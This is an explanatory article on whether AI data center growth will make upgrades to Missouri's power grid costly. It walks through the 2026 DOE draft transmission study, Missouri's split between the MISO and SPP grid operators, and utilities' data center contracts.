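# AI Data Centers and the Cost of Upgrading Missouri's Power Grid

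## What did the August 2026 reports say, and how does Missouri's grid work?

On August 24, 2026, KBIA, the University of Missouri's public radio station in Columbia, published *Study: AI growth requires huge electric grid upgrades*, an article by Jana Rose Schleis on a federal report about the country's power lines. Schleis reported that about 4,000 miles of line will need replacing each year for the next few decades, and that US electricity consumption may rise by 16% to 25% by 2034. Much of that rise comes from data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI).

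Much of the article was about money. Katie Jereza, the assistant secretary who heads the US Department of Energy's Office of Electricity, was visiting Jefferson City, the state capital, that day. She expected data centers to pay their share, and cited a voluntary pledge signed by technology companies, utilities and governors. Geoff Marke, chief economist at the Missouri Office of the Public Counsel, feared that households would carry more of the cost if regulators divided it badly. The two were discussing somewhat different costs. Jereza spoke of upgrades "for their generation", which taken literally means power plants. Marke was worried about transmission, the high-voltage lines and substations that carry power from the plants to local networks.

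The federal report, the *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026), or Needs Study, is a draft that the Department of Energy released on July 9, more than six weeks before the KBIA article. The Federal Power Act requires the department to conduct such a study every three years. This one covers the whole country and reports results for 20 planning regions rather than individual states. In its press release, *DOE's Office of Electricity Publishes 2026 Draft National Transmission Needs Study* (2026), the department invited public comments until September 7 and attributed the need for new lines to data centers, domestic manufacturing, other large industrial loads and a growing economy. Early coverage treated the report as a national story. NOTUS's *Trump's Draft Report on the State of the Nation's Power Grid* (2026) led with the estimate that data centers could use up to 12% of the nation's electricity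 by 2028.

Other outlets added Missouri to the headline when they republished the KBIA piece. States Newsroom, a network of newsrooms that cover state government, ran it on August 27 as *Missouri power grid faces costly upgrades as AI data centers drive electricity demand*. KCUR, the public radio station in Kansas City, ran Schleis's article under the same headline a day later. Neither outlet changed the figures, so readers could easily mistake 4,000 miles a year for a Missouri figure. KCUR also added a summary line about consumer advocates who fear that ordinary customers will pay "unless new laws are passed", although Schleis had reported that Missouri lawmakers had already passed new consumer protections.

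The Missouri headline may still be right, but a national estimate cannot establish that. The evidence that could is spread among several utilities, two regional grid operators and two sets of regulators, and it is hard to understand without knowing roughly how the grid works and who runs each part.

### From the power plant to the customer

Most power plants turn heat into electricity. Coal, oil and nuclear plants boil water and use the steam to drive a turbine, as the Missouri Department of Natural Resources explains in its guide for the public. Wind turns the blades of a generator directly, and solar panels generate electricity without moving parts.

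A transformer next to the power plant raises the voltage. Power is voltage multiplied by current, and the power a wire loses as heat grows with the square of the current. Doubling the voltage therefore halves the current needed to carry the same power and cuts the loss to a quarter. American transmission lines typically run at 69 to 765 kilovolts (kV, thousands of volts), according to the Needs Study, and lines of 230 kV and above generally carry power long distances between states or regions. At the other end, substations lower the voltage and feed the distribution network, the poles and underground cables along streets that supply homes and shops. A very large data center usually has its own substation and connects to the transmission system, so it can require new high-voltage equipment even where the neighborhood wires are in good condition.

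A line's thermal limit is the most power it can carry before the current overheats the wire, making it stretch and sag toward trees or the ground. Voltage also has to stay close to its intended level at each substation, and the whole system has to return to its frequency of 60 cycles a second after a disturbance such as the sudden loss of a generator. Operators keep the flow on each line low enough to meet all of these limits, with a margin in case another piece of equipment fails.

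A full transmission line raises the cost of electricity before it causes blackouts. Suppose a city needs 600 megawatts (MW), and a distant plant can supply all of it at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh), but the line between them can safely carry only 500 MW. A plant inside the city that charges $50 per MWh must supply the last 100 MW, which adds $3,000 an hour. This extra cost is called congestion, and removing it is one of the main reasons to build transmission, along with improving reliability, replacing worn-out lines, and connecting new plants and customers. Instead of building a new line, utilities can rebuild an old one or replace the wires on its existing towers with wires that carry more power, which is called reconductoring. Jereza said in Jefferson City that the federal government would soon announce funding for reconductoring.

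### Why a data center is an unusual customer

A megawatt (MW) is a rate, like a car's speed, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is an amount, like the distance the car covers. A data center that draws 100 MW uses 100 MWh in an hour, and would use 876,000 MWh if it ran at that rate for all 8,760 hours of a year. Real data centers draw somewhat less than their maximum, so this is a ceiling. Missouri's 2.9 million residential customers bought 35.2 million MWh in 2024, or about 12 MWh each, according to federal figures in RateWatt's *Missouri Electricity*. A 100 MW data center can therefore use as much electricity in a year as about 72,000 Missouri homes.

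Data centers differ from households in when they use power as well as how much they use. Households use far more power on a hot afternoon or a freezing morning than on a mild April night. Utilities must build enough plants and lines to meet peak demand, and much of that equipment sits idle the rest of the time. A data center runs day and night. The power it buys when demand is low helps pay for this equipment, but the data center also adds most or all of its load at the peak, when the grid may have no spare capacity. Whether other customers gain or lose depends largely on which effect is larger and on who pays for whatever the utility has to add.

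Data centers also add demand quickly. American utilities had little growth to plan for from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s, when national electricity generation was roughly flat. Generation then rose to a record 4,430 terawatt-hours (TWh, millions of MWh) in 2025, up 2.8% in a year, according to federal data cited in Enerdata's *US electricity generation hits new record at 4,430 TWh in 2025* (2026). A town takes decades to grow by 72,000 homes, which gives its utility time to prepare, but a developer can build a data center in a few years and can choose between states. Governor Mike Kehoe told a summit of politicians and utility executives in October 2026 that speed is now key in the competition for these projects, according to Grumke's *Missouri politicians and utility executives discuss data centers, future of power* (2026). Transmission lines take longer to build. The department's analysts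 list permits from several levels of government, public opposition and disputes over who pays among the things that can delay or stop a line.

Data centers have become the main driver of growth in the 20-year plan that Ameren Missouri, the state's largest electric utility, published in September (Grumke, 2026, *Data centers drive huge power plant buildout in Ameren Missouri 20-year plan*). On December 4, the company asked the state for permission to develop six more energy projects, again citing data centers as one of the reasons (Kroesen, 2026, *Ameren Missouri seeks approval for six new energy projects across the state*).

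### Who runs what in Missouri

No single company or agency runs Missouri's grid. Investor-owned utilities serve its two big cities. Ameren Missouri covers St. Louis and the east of the state, and Evergy covers the Kansas City area, according to ElectricChoice.com's *Missouri Electricity Rates* (2026). KBIA's *Ameren makes long-term plans for more nuclear power* (2025) reports that Ameren also supplies most of mid-Missouri and operates the state's only nuclear plant, in Callaway County. Ameren has 40% of Missouri's residential customers, according to Insight Engine's *Missouri Utilities*, a database of utility regulation. Evergy operates in the state through Evergy Metro and Evergy Missouri West, and Evergy Missouri West has 11% of residential customers.

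Ameren Missouri belongs to one regional grid operator, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), and Evergy belongs to another, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP). A regional grid operator runs the wholesale market in which plants sell their output, decides from minute to minute which plants should run, and plans the major lines that its members build. It owns no power lines itself. According to GridInfo's *Directory of Power Plants in Missouri*, SPP also includes the plants of Empire District Electric, a smaller investor-owned utility in southwest Missouri, and those of the city of Springfield.

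In rural Missouri, by contrast, most customers belong to electric cooperatives, which they own themselves. Associated Electric Cooperative's *Tiers of Trust* (2024) recounts the history of this three-level system. Local cooperatives deliver power to homes and farms, regional cooperatives own much of the transmission, and Associated Electric, at the top, generates or buys the power. Govly's directory entry, *Associated Electric Cooperative Inc*, reports that it has 51 local cooperatives in Missouri, Oklahoma and Iowa, with more than 2.1 million "member-consumers". That must be a count of people, since Missouri has only 2.9 million residential accounts and Ameren holds two-fifths of them.

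Associated Electric belongs to neither MISO nor SPP, as the Missouri Public Service Commission noted in a 2013 order. In November 2026, GridInfo's *Associated Electric Cooperative, Inc* still listed it as a balancing authority, meaning that it itself matches supply to demand, moment by moment, within its own area. That area produces 23.5 TWh a year, 48% of it from coal and 40% from natural gas.

City utilities are spread across all three systems. GridInfo's directory lists Macon's plant in Associated Electric's area, Malden's in SPP and Marceline's in MISO.

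| Utility | Owner | Grid operator | Who sets retail rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameren Missouri | Investors | MISO | Public Service Commission |
| Evergy Metro and Evergy Missouri West | Investors | SPP | Public Service Commission |
| Empire District Electric | Investors | SPP | Public Service Commission |
| Cooperatives supplied by Associated Electric | Their customers | None; Associated Electric balances its own area | The cooperatives' elected boards |
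| City utilities | Cities | MISO, SPP or Associated Electric's area | City councils or utility boards |

Engineers and regulators call the border between two such systems a seam, and the commission noted in its 2013 order that few states have three seams. Seams cause two problems. Moving power across one can incur an extra charge. Electricity also flows over every available path, so a sale between two MISO members may load lines owned by an SPP utility, which isn't paid for that use. The seams also mean that no single plan shows the cost of upgrading Missouri's grid. MISO, SPP and the cooperatives each have part of the information, and both regional plans cover many other states.

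SPP's territory covered 552,885 square miles and had about 18 million people, according to Southwest Power Pool's *Power MO* (2024), a briefing for Missouri officials. Its main planning exercise looks ten years ahead. For the 2025 round, its staff and members held about 150 meetings and considered 3,750 possible solutions, according to Southwest Power Pool's *Missouri PSC Public Meeting with SPP RTO Status Update* (2025). MISO revises its plan every year. On August 19, 2026, five days before the KBIA article, MISO (2026) told Missouri's regulators that the current round focuses on members' local needs and load growth, and it listed "Large Load Enablement" as a separate line of work.

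Missouri's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission (PSC), sets the prices that investor-owned utilities may charge, and a utility needs a certificate from it before building a large power plant. Ameren regularly brings it both kinds of case. In July 2026 the company asked for higher prices to cover new infrastructure and power plants (Schleis, 2026, *Ameren asks to raise prices for upgraded infrastructure, new power plants*). Ameren Missouri's *2025 IRP Annual Update* (2025) describes two earlier cases: the PSC approved an 800 MW gas plant on the site of the old Meramec coal plant, and in May 2025 Ameren submitted a proposal for special terms for very large customers. The Office of the Public Counsel, where Marke works, represents customers in such cases but has no vote. The PSC also takes part in regional planning but does not control it. One of its members, Kayla Hahn, sat on SPP's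 committee of state regulators in 2025.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power sales and interstate transmission. It also approves the rules MISO and SPP use to plan lines and divide their cost. FERC's Order 1920, from 2024, requires transmission providers to plan at least 20 years ahead, repeat the planning every five years, and have a default method for dividing the cost of lines roughly in proportion to who benefits. According to the August article, nine transmission utilities, including Ameren and Evergy, had asked FERC for the right to build large multistate lines without first bidding against other developers. A Missouri household's monthly bill therefore includes some costs decided by the PSC and others decided by FERC.

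### How much electricity Missouri uses

Missouri customers bought 77.8 million MWh of electricity in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in its *Missouri Electricity Profile 2024* (2025). That is an average load of about 8,900 MW. The state's plants could produce up to 20,419 MW in summer. Not all of that difference is spare capacity, because demand on the hottest and coldest days runs far above the average, some plants are always down for repair, and wind and solar plants produce only when the weather allows.

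Coal is still the main fuel for Missouri's power plants, supplying 57.2% of the electricity they generated in 2024, according to EIA data in *List of power stations in Missouri*. Nuclear power supplied 15.5%, all from Callaway, and natural gas supplied 15.1%. Wind supplied 10%, hydroelectric plants 1.5%, and large solar plants 0.3%.

Those plants generated 66.9 million MWh, almost 11 million less than customers bought. Other states supplied the difference, which was about 14% of sales, not counting power lost on the way to customers. By 2025, the share had grown to over 15% of Missouri's electricity needs, according to the Missouri Department of Natural Resources (2026). In its State Energy Plan, released on September 30, 2026, the department made more in-state generation a priority, arguing that imports send jobs and tax revenue elsewhere. Imports also need transmission lines, so the balance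 between local and distant plants affects how many lines the state needs.

In 2010 Missouri still generated more electricity than its customers bought, producing 92.3 million MWh and selling them 86.1 million, according to EIA's *Missouri Electricity Profile 2010* (2012). By 2024 generation had fallen by more than a quarter and sales by about a tenth, so data centers are arriving in a state that uses less electricity than it did in 2010. The grid may still lack room for them, because annual sales are a poor guide to peak demand or to spare capacity at a particular substation, and the state has fewer megawatts of plant than it had in 2010. Data centers drawing a steady 1,000 MW between them would add about 11% to Missouri's 2024 electricity sales.

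## What does the federal study find, and how much of it concerns Missouri?

Section 216 of the Federal Power Act requires the Secretary of Energy to conduct the Needs Study in consultation with the affected states and tribes. The first study was due by August 2006. Based on the results, the secretary may designate a "national interest electric transmission corridor" where a shortage of transmission harms consumers or is likely to. The Department of Energy and FERC can then use federal financing and permitting powers to get lines built there.

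On August 12, twelve days before the KBIA article, Energy Secretary Chris Wright dropped the three corridors the government was considering, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces Cancellation of Three Proposed National Interest Electric Transmission Corridors* (2026). The previous administration had selected the corridors (Lake Erie–Canada, Southwestern Grid Connector and Tribal Energy Access) for further review in December 2024. The department said the designation process had failed to improve reliability or lower costs, and had caused confusion in some communities. It pointed instead to its loans and grants for transmission, including a $1.9 billion program announced in March to increase the grid's capacity. The announcement does not mention Missouri. The cancellation does not change section 216, so the department could still cite the Needs Study to support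 a new corridor later.

### What counts as a need

The Department of Energy defines a transmission "need" broadly in the study, as a present or expected capacity constraint, or congestion, in a geographic area. A capacity constraint is any limit on moving power that makes the grid less reliable, restricts transfers between neighboring regions or keeps cheap electricity from reaching customers.

This definition does not require the benefits of a new line to exceed its cost. If the full line in the earlier example cost its city $3,000 an hour for 100 hours a year, that would be a transmission need, but saving $300,000 a year might never repay the cost of a new line. The department acknowledges that relieving congestion may not save enough to justify the investment. New England shows how the costs can outweigh the savings. Its congestion costs are among the lowest in the country because utilities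 there built a great deal of transmission over the past decade, but customers now pay about $22 per MWh for it, more than twice the average in other organized markets.

Better equipment on an existing line can relieve a constraint without a new line, and so can a power plant on the customers' side of the constraint or a cut in demand there. The department says its purpose is "not to prescribe particular solutions", and it leaves the choice of projects to utilities, regional planners and the states.

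The department's analysts identified the needs using market prices, records of completed lines, more than 120 published reports, and the results of two national computer models. Much of this material predates the July 2026 cover date. The line records end in 2024, the main price analysis ends in 2023, and most of the regional plans date from 2023 to 2025.

### What utilities have built, and why

The Department of Energy found that utilities and other developers put about 85,000 circuit-miles of new, upgraded and rebuilt power lines into service between 2016 and 2024, equal to about 16% of the existing network. A circuit-mile is one mile of one electrical circuit, so a mile of towers carrying two circuits counts as two. Two-thirds of the mileage is on the lower-voltage part of the system, at 69 or 138 kV, and only 4% runs at 500 kV or above. The reported cost averaged $13 billion a year, but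 the true figure is probably higher because some projects in the database have no cost listed.

The pace was fairly steady, at 8,700 to 12,500 circuit-miles a year, until it fell to about 3,600 in 2024. That fall may not be real. The analysts point out that completions are uneven from year to year, and the Department of Energy's supplement shows that they exported the records in January 2025, when the database may not yet have included some projects finished in 2024.

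The database lists one main reason for each project. Reliability, meaning the need to meet grid performance standards, accounted for 38% of the mileage. Aging equipment accounted for 20%, load growth for 17%, the connection of new power plants for 13% and congestion relief for only 0.5%.

The 17% includes any increase in demand, whether from a data center, an oil field or a new suburb, so it doesn't show how much data centers alone have required. Texas accounts for about 6,500 of these circuit-miles. Outside Texas, load growth was the main reason for only about an eighth of the mileage. Each project is also assigned only one reason, which hides overlap. A utility may replace a line from 1965 because it is worn out and choose a larger replacement because a data center is coming, yet the whole project will count as either aging equipment or load growth.

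The Department of Energy cites estimates by the consulting firm Grid Strategies that grid congestion cost the country $21 billion in 2022, $11 billion in 2023 and $12 billion in 2024. The 2022 figure was the highest because of high natural gas prices and severe weather, including Winter Storm Elliott in December. Spread over all the electricity used in the country, the 2024 cost comes to about $2.80 per MWh.

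Much of this cost comes from a small share of the year's hours. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared wholesale prices at the two ends of 65 existing or possible transmission links and found that about half the value of added capacity would come from 5% of the hours, or about 440 hours a year. The cause was often an incorrect forecast from the day before, but cold weather and very high demand also contributed.

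This timing matters a great deal for data centers that can cut their power use or switch to their own generators. During an East Coast heat wave in the summer of 2026, Wright told grid operators to move data centers onto their generators, NOTUS reported. A data center that reliably switched to its generators in the worst hours would strain the lines much less than one would expect from its annual consumption.

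### Where the 4,000 miles a year come from

The KBIA article's figure of 4,000 miles of line a year is an estimate by the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, of how much of the existing network utilities would have to replace because of its age. It is not an estimate of what AI requires, and Brattle published it in June 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Utilities built most of the network in the 1960s and 1970s, and those lines are now reaching the end of their useful lives. Brattle put the cost of replacing them at about $10 billion a year, roughly a third of what the industry was then investing in transmission. The Department of Energy repeats both figures in a passage on aging infrastructure, separate from its discussion of data centers.

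Utilities would therefore face this expense even if nobody built another data center. They would also have to do the work faster. Between 2016 and 2024, aging equipment was the main reason for about 17,600 circuit-miles of work, or just under 2,000 a year. Brattle considered twice that pace necessary. Even Brattle's pace of 4,000 circuit-miles a year would cover less than 1% of the network annually, so more than three-quarters of today's lines would still be in place after 30 years.

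Data centers could still make replacement more expensive. A utility that expects them may install larger wires and transformers than it otherwise would, or replace a line ten years early. The extra cost of AI would then be the cost of that project minus the cost of the one the utility would have carried out anyway. The study does not estimate this extra cost for the country or any region.

### How much growth the forecasters expect

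Planners across the country now expect load growth to be the main reason for new transmission. The range of 16% to 25% growth by 2034 that KBIA reported combines two forecasts of the nation's total electricity use. EIA projects 16%. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards and compiles forecasts from utilities and grid operators, projects 25%, from 4,281 TWh in 2024 to 5,353 TWh in 2034. The Department of Energy attributes the expected growth to data centers, cryptocurrency mining, new factories, and the switch to electricity in transport, industry and buildings, but does not estimate how much each will contribute.

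Its separate figures for data centers cover a wide range. Lawrence Berkeley researchers estimated that data centers would use between 6.7% and 12% of the country's electricity by 2028. NOTUS's coverage quoted only the upper figure. The researchers expect data centers' consumption to grow by 13% to 27% a year from 2023 to 2028, which would nearly double it at the low end and more than triple it at the high end. FERC's range for growth in peak demand by 2030 is wider still, from 13,000 MW to 55,000 MW. Nobody knows how quickly developers can obtain equipment and power supplies, how flexible data centers will be, or how much more efficient computing will become.

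The highest projections the department cites show data centers' annual electricity use growing by somewhat more than 400 TWh by 2030. NERC forecasts that annual use for all purposes will grow by 1,072 TWh by 2034. If both were right, data centers would account for well over a third of the increase. This comparison is rough because the forecasts come from different sources and end in different years. It also measures electricity consumption, and the cost of lines doesn't rise in proportion to consumption. A data center may need far more new transmission at the end of a weak line than beside a strong substation.

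The growth will also be uneven across the country. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, estimated data center demand for each state. The department's summary lists Virginia, Texas, Arizona and Oregon among the states with the largest expected increases and does not mention Missouri.

The study's attention to AI is new. According to NOTUS, concern about the transition to clean energy dominated the 2023 edition, but the 2026 draft mentions it only in passing. The draft's market data mostly end in 2023, so they don't reflect a later rise in congestion costs in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia. NOTUS reported that those costs rose from more than $1 billion in 2023 to $7.3 billion in 2025. Bottlenecks there already hinder power deliveries to data centers in Virginia.

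For the years up to 2050, the Department of Energy relied on two sets of model results from 2024, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory's *Standard Scenarios* and the department's own *National Transmission Planning Study*. These models take an assumed level of demand and calculate the cheapest combination of power plants and lines that would meet it. The results depend heavily on that assumption, and the department found that the amount of transmission required correlated strongly with growth in demand.

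The department does not report how much data center demand either model assumed. It warns that expectations for large loads are changing rapidly in 2026, and that the published models "may not accurately reflect the current landscape of future energy markets". If the models assumed too little demand, they would tend to understate the need for lines. Such an error would change little in the draft, however, because its two-page chapter on the models concludes that the country needs substantial investment without giving any figures for miles, capacity or dollars. The chapter also does not name the connections with the greatest need for expansion, although the introduction describes it as exploring which ones those are.

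### Missouri's place in the regional figures

The study splits Missouri between two of its 20 regions. According to the table in the Department of Energy's supplement, lines in SPP's part of the state belong to SPP South, and all other Missouri lines belong to MISO Central. The table does not name Associated Electric, but by this rule the cooperative's Missouri lines count toward MISO Central even though it isn't a member of MISO.

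| Region | Area | Average cost of completed lines per year, 2016–2024 | Circuit-miles per year | Cost per MWh of load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISO Central | Missouri outside SPP, Indiana, most of Illinois, parts of Kentucky and Michigan | $1.3 billion | 980 | $4.60 |
| SPP South | SPP's part of Missouri, Kansas, Oklahoma, parts of Arkansas, New Mexico and Texas | $520 million | 470 | $2.80 |
| United States | All regions, and lines between them | $13 billion | 9,400 | $3.50 |

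These averages of past work do not show what either region will have to build, and most of the money went to other states. Based on the Department of Energy's cost figures, customers in the two regions together use about 470 TWh a year. Missouri customers bought 77.8 TWh in 2024, about a sixth of that. The study doesn't show that utilities spread their projects in proportion to sales, so we can't assume that Missouri's share of the spending was also a sixth. For the same reason, the higher cost per MWh in MISO Central doesn't mean that Ameren's customers paid more for new lines than Evergy's did.

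The regional totals also leave out lines that would join the two halves of Missouri. The analysts classified any line with its ends in different regions as interregional, so a line between Ameren's system and Evergy's would count toward a national category even if it never left the state. That category averaged only 150 circuit-miles a year.

A summary map in the study sorts each region's current needs into four types: better reliability, less congestion within the region, more capacity to trade power with neighbors, and more help from neighbors when supplies are short. The map does not express these needs as costs or projects. Its caption cites the supplement for the method, but the supplement neither lists needs by region nor explains how the analysts assigned them.

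### Congestion and storms in Missouri

A few passages about particular places and events are more useful for Missouri. The Department of Energy, citing SPP's market monitor, reports that congestion persisted in 2023 along SPP's southeastern edge, from northern Missouri to southern Oklahoma. It calls this edge the boundary between "intermittent and conventional generation". SPP's wind farms are mainly in the west, while demand is higher in the east, and historically few lines have connected the two. Congestion cost more than $4 per MWh of load across SPP in 2023, one of the highest rates among the country's grid operators.

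This pattern comes largely from where the wind blows and where people live, not from Missouri's data centers, but they could make it worse or better depending on where they connect. A data center on the expensive side of a full line adds to the demand that cheap power can't reach, while one on the other side could use wind power that would otherwise be wasted. New York's grid operator expects new large customers in the north and west of that state to reduce local congestion in this way.

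A single customer can have a large effect on a weak part of the grid. The most congested line in SPP in 2023 was a 230 kV line in North Dakota, and the market monitor attributed the congestion to 220 MW of new commercial load, a plausible size for one data center. This is the study's clearest example of what could happen in Missouri, but it would take a local engineering study to determine whether a particular Missouri line is as weak.

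Winter Storm Elliott, in December 2022, strained the grid on both sides of the state. Strong winds increased the output expected from wind farms, and the extra power caused congestion as it flowed east into Missouri. With equipment also out of service, one SPP member cut off some customers to keep voltages from falling too low. Severe congestion also led to local transmission emergencies in Missouri and Wisconsin. Meanwhile, MISO sent Associated Electric 1,000 MW, more than a third of the average output of the power plants in the cooperative's area. The storm is good evidence for the value of connections across Missouri's seams, but it provides little evidence about AI because the trouble came from extreme cold, equipment failures and a shortage of transmission paths.

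Evidence on the MISO side of the state is less consistent. In its press release, the Department of Energy listed MISO among the regions where new internal lines have the highest potential to relieve "high congestion costs". The study itself ranks MISO and New England as the least congested organized markets, at less than $1 per MWh of load in 2023. Yet it also reports that congestion in MISO that year cost $1.1 billion in the day-ahead market and $1.8 billion in the real-time market. The regional cost table suggests that MISO's customers use about 650 TWh a year, so these sums come to about $1.70 and $2.80 per MWh. The analysts caution that regions calculate congestion differently, which may explain part of the gap. Until the department reconciles the figures, they are a poor basis for judging whether congestion in Ameren's region is high or low.

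The Department of Energy is clearer about the causes of congestion. Grid Strategies attributed 45% of MISO's real-time congestion in 2023 to a lack of capacity for new wind power. MISO's market monitor, Potomac Economics, found that the region could have saved $270 million that year by adjusting the limits on existing lines. Many operators use a fixed limit that assumes hot weather, but a line can safely carry more power on a cool day because the air cools the wire. A line can also briefly exceed its normal limit in an emergency. Adjusting these limits requires far less construction than a new line.

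The study contains no comparable measure for rural Missouri. Economists calculate congestion costs from differences in wholesale prices within an organized market, and Associated Electric does not belong to one. For areas outside these markets, Grid Strategies used demand to scale up the costs it found elsewhere.

### Does the study support the Missouri headline?

Neither the study nor its supplement contains a cost for upgrading Missouri's grid, partly because the reporting is by region. California has a grid operator that covers most of the state, so the Department of Energy can cite that operator's estimate of $45.8 billion to $63.2 billion for transmission over 20 years. Missouri is divided between grid regions and has no equivalent estimate. The plans that MISO and SPP approved in 2024 total $21.8 billion and $7.7 billion, but those figures cover each operator's whole territory.

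The choice of sources is another reason. The Department of Energy's supplement lists the reports the analysts reviewed, which include plans by utilities in Arizona, Georgia, Idaho and several other states. None is by a Missouri utility or state agency, so the analysts did not directly use Ameren's and Evergy's data center forecasts.

The study also contains no estimate of AI's share of transmission costs, even at the national level. It comes closest in its account of PJM, where the utility Dominion proposed 44 projects in response to growing demand from data centers. Elsewhere, other kinds of large loads are responsible. SPP's planners found seven times as many basic reliability needs in 2024 as in 2023, and the two areas where they were most concerned about voltage, in New Mexico and North Dakota, were growing mainly because of oil and gas. Evergy belongs to SPP, and its customers may pay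 part of the cost of regional projects built for such reasons, so a rise in their transmission charges would not by itself be evidence that AI caused it.

The national findings make it plausible that data centers will make grid upgrades in Missouri costly. Old lines need replacing, demand is growing, and parts of the state's grid already run short of capacity under difficult conditions. But establishing the claim would require knowing where the data centers will connect, which lines will overload as a result, and what the utilities would have built without them. That information is in the utilities' plans and in the engineering studies for individual customers.

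### What state officials want the department to add

A final version could fill some of these gaps. In a September 4 letter, *Comments on the U.S. Department of Energy 2026 National Transmission Needs Study* (2026), David Terry, president of the National Association of State Energy Officials (NASEO), supported the main findings on load growth and on transmission lines between regions. He also asked for several additions. NASEO represents the energy offices of all the states and territories, and Emily Wilbur of Missouri sits on its board.

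NASEO asked the department to analyze how far new equipment on existing lines would reduce the need for new ones. The results could substantially change the cost in a region like MISO, where the market monitor has already found savings from better use of existing lines. NASEO also wants the department to include more state and regional studies, and to use utilities' resource plans to fill gaps outside the organized markets. It gave the Southeast and the West as examples, but the same approach would help with Associated Electric's area.

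Terry's letter also stresses the risk of getting long-term demand forecasts wrong. Many states, according to the letter, now favor "least-regret" projects, which would be worth building under a range of assumptions about growth. A line that relieves existing congestion and helps in winter storms might qualify. A line worth building only if a particular group of data centers arrives would be riskier, and other customers could be left paying for it if the developers changed their minds. To improve the forecasts, NASEO recommended that state and federal officials work together and use AI tools and economic development data. It also suggested updating the study continuously instead of every three years.

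The Department of Energy said in July that it would hold roundtables around the country over the summer and incorporate comments into the final study "as appropriate". It did not give a publication date.

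## How much power will Missouri's data centers need, and which plants would supply it?

Missouri will have 11 data centers running by the end of 2026, with a combined capacity of about 340 MW. Developers plan 50 more, which would bring the total to more than 7,400 MW, according to *Missouri's data center power demand is set to grow 20-fold* (Higginbotham and Sergent, 2026). The Axios article is based on records from Cleanview, a market research firm. Most of the growth would be around Kansas City.

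If all these data centers ran at full capacity all year, they would use about 65 TWh (7,400 MW × 8,760 hours). At a more realistic average of 80% of capacity, they would use about 52 TWh, two-thirds of the electricity Missouri customers bought in 2024. Nearly all of that 52 TWh would be new demand, because the 11 data centers in the first group account for about 2.4 TWh.

The 80% is an assumption, and others use different ones. Cleanview considers two-thirds of capacity typical, which gives 43 TWh. *Direct Testimony of Matt Michels* (2026) assumes that Ameren Missouri's large customers would average 85% of their peak demand, which gives 55 TWh. Michels is the utility's director of corporate analysis and was testifying in support of a new gas plant. The gap between these estimates is large, but demand depends more on how many of the 50 projects developers build.

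### Why planned projects overstate demand

A developer can apply for land and power in several places but build in only one. Each utility may count the project as possible demand, and a database may list each site separately. Other projects fail before the developer gets permission to use the land.

In August 2026, Beltline Energy, a renewable energy company, withdrew its proposal for a $16 billion data center in Pacific, a small city southwest of St. Louis, as Oladimeji (2026) reported in *Beltline Energy Pulls Data Center Proposal in Pacific*. The company had wanted the city to rezone land for the project on a 500-acre property. Opponents raised environmental concerns and a possible conflict of interest, because one of the landowners sat on the county's planning and zoning commission when Beltline's subsidiary applied. The city imposed a one-year moratorium on new data center applications,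 and Beltline withdrew two days later. Mayor Debbie Kelley confirmed the withdrawal on August 7.

Beltline was still seeking zoning for its proposed $16 billion project. Google has announced a $15 billion data center in Montgomery County, which state officials called the largest single private investment in Missouri's history, according to Fortune (2026). Google is much further along than Beltline. Both Google and Amazon have signed contracts with Ameren for data centers in rural Missouri, according to Reuters' *Ameren's 2.1-GW Gas Plant Falls Short of Data Center Power Demand*.

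Before Pacific, developers withdrew data center proposals in St. Charles and St. Joseph. In August 2025, the developer CRG Cumulus withdrew its permit application for a 440-acre site in St. Charles, according to KBIA's *Public opposition sinks St. Charles data center plans* (2025). In June 2026, the developer of a proposed 130-acre campus in St. Joseph withdrew its rezoning and annexation requests, according to Oladimeji's *Developer Withdraws Data Center Proposal in St. Joseph, Missouri* (2026).

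Other setbacks are harder to classify. The developer of an AI data center planned for Kansas City's Northland withdrew its application for bonds from Port KC, the city's port authority (Ledonne, 2026), but could still build with other financing. In Festus, south of St. Louis, CRG (2026) presented a design "meaningfully smaller" than the city's ordinance allows, so an estimate based on the permitted size would be too high.

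Delays are common elsewhere too. Analysts at Sightline Climate told Axios that as many as half of the data centers due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late. Developers have already canceled 45 projects on Cleanview's list, but Higginbotham and Sergent do not say how many of those were in Missouri.

Even a data center under construction may need less from the grid than its size suggests. The technology company Nebius broke ground in May on an 800 MW campus in Independence, near Kansas City, and its chairman expects the first phase to open by mid-2027. The campus will eventually run on its own gas plant at the site of the retired Blue Valley power station, which Nebius plans to expand from 250 MW to about 1,100 MW by the end of 2029. The plant will still burn gas and emit carbon dioxide, but a forecast of what Missouri's utilities must supply should not include all 800 MW.

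### Inquiries, contracts and construction

A signed electric service agreement is much better evidence of future demand than an announcement, because the customer agrees to buy power up to a stated peak and it is expensive to back out. The two large utilities have now signed such agreements for several gigawatts (GW).

| Stage | Ameren Missouri | Evergy, in Kansas and Missouri |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiries and negotiations | No total in Michels's testimony | More than 15 GW from large customers |
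| Signed service agreements | 2.8 GW | 2.5 GW for five data center projects, plus 0.5 GW for other large customers |
| Construction and operation | Amazon and Google projects in development | One data center project began taking power in March 2026 |

The 15 GW figure for Evergy comes from the investment site Zacks. It nearly equals the capacity of all the company's power plants, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a forecast. The contract figures are firmer. Utility Dive reported them from Evergy's second-quarter earnings call in August, and Stock Alarm's transcript of the call shows that the other 500 MW includes Panasonic and some smaller data centers.

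Ameren's agreements with data centers have advanced quickly. In February 2025 it had construction agreements, an earlier commitment than a service agreement, for just over 2 GW. In August 2025 KBIA (2025) reported that five projects totaling 2.27 GW had taken steps toward committing. Ameren then signed service agreements for 2.8 GW in February and May 2026.

Evergy's total covers both Kansas and Missouri, so contracts for data centers in Missouri come to between 2.8 GW, if all of Evergy's are in Kansas, and 5.3 GW, if none are. At Ameren's 85% load factor, that would be 21 to 39 TWh a year, or about 27% to 51% of the electricity Missouri bought in 2024. This range excludes data centers with their own power plants and any that city utilities or cooperatives supply. It is still a better starting point than 52 TWh, because customers have signed contracts for all of it.

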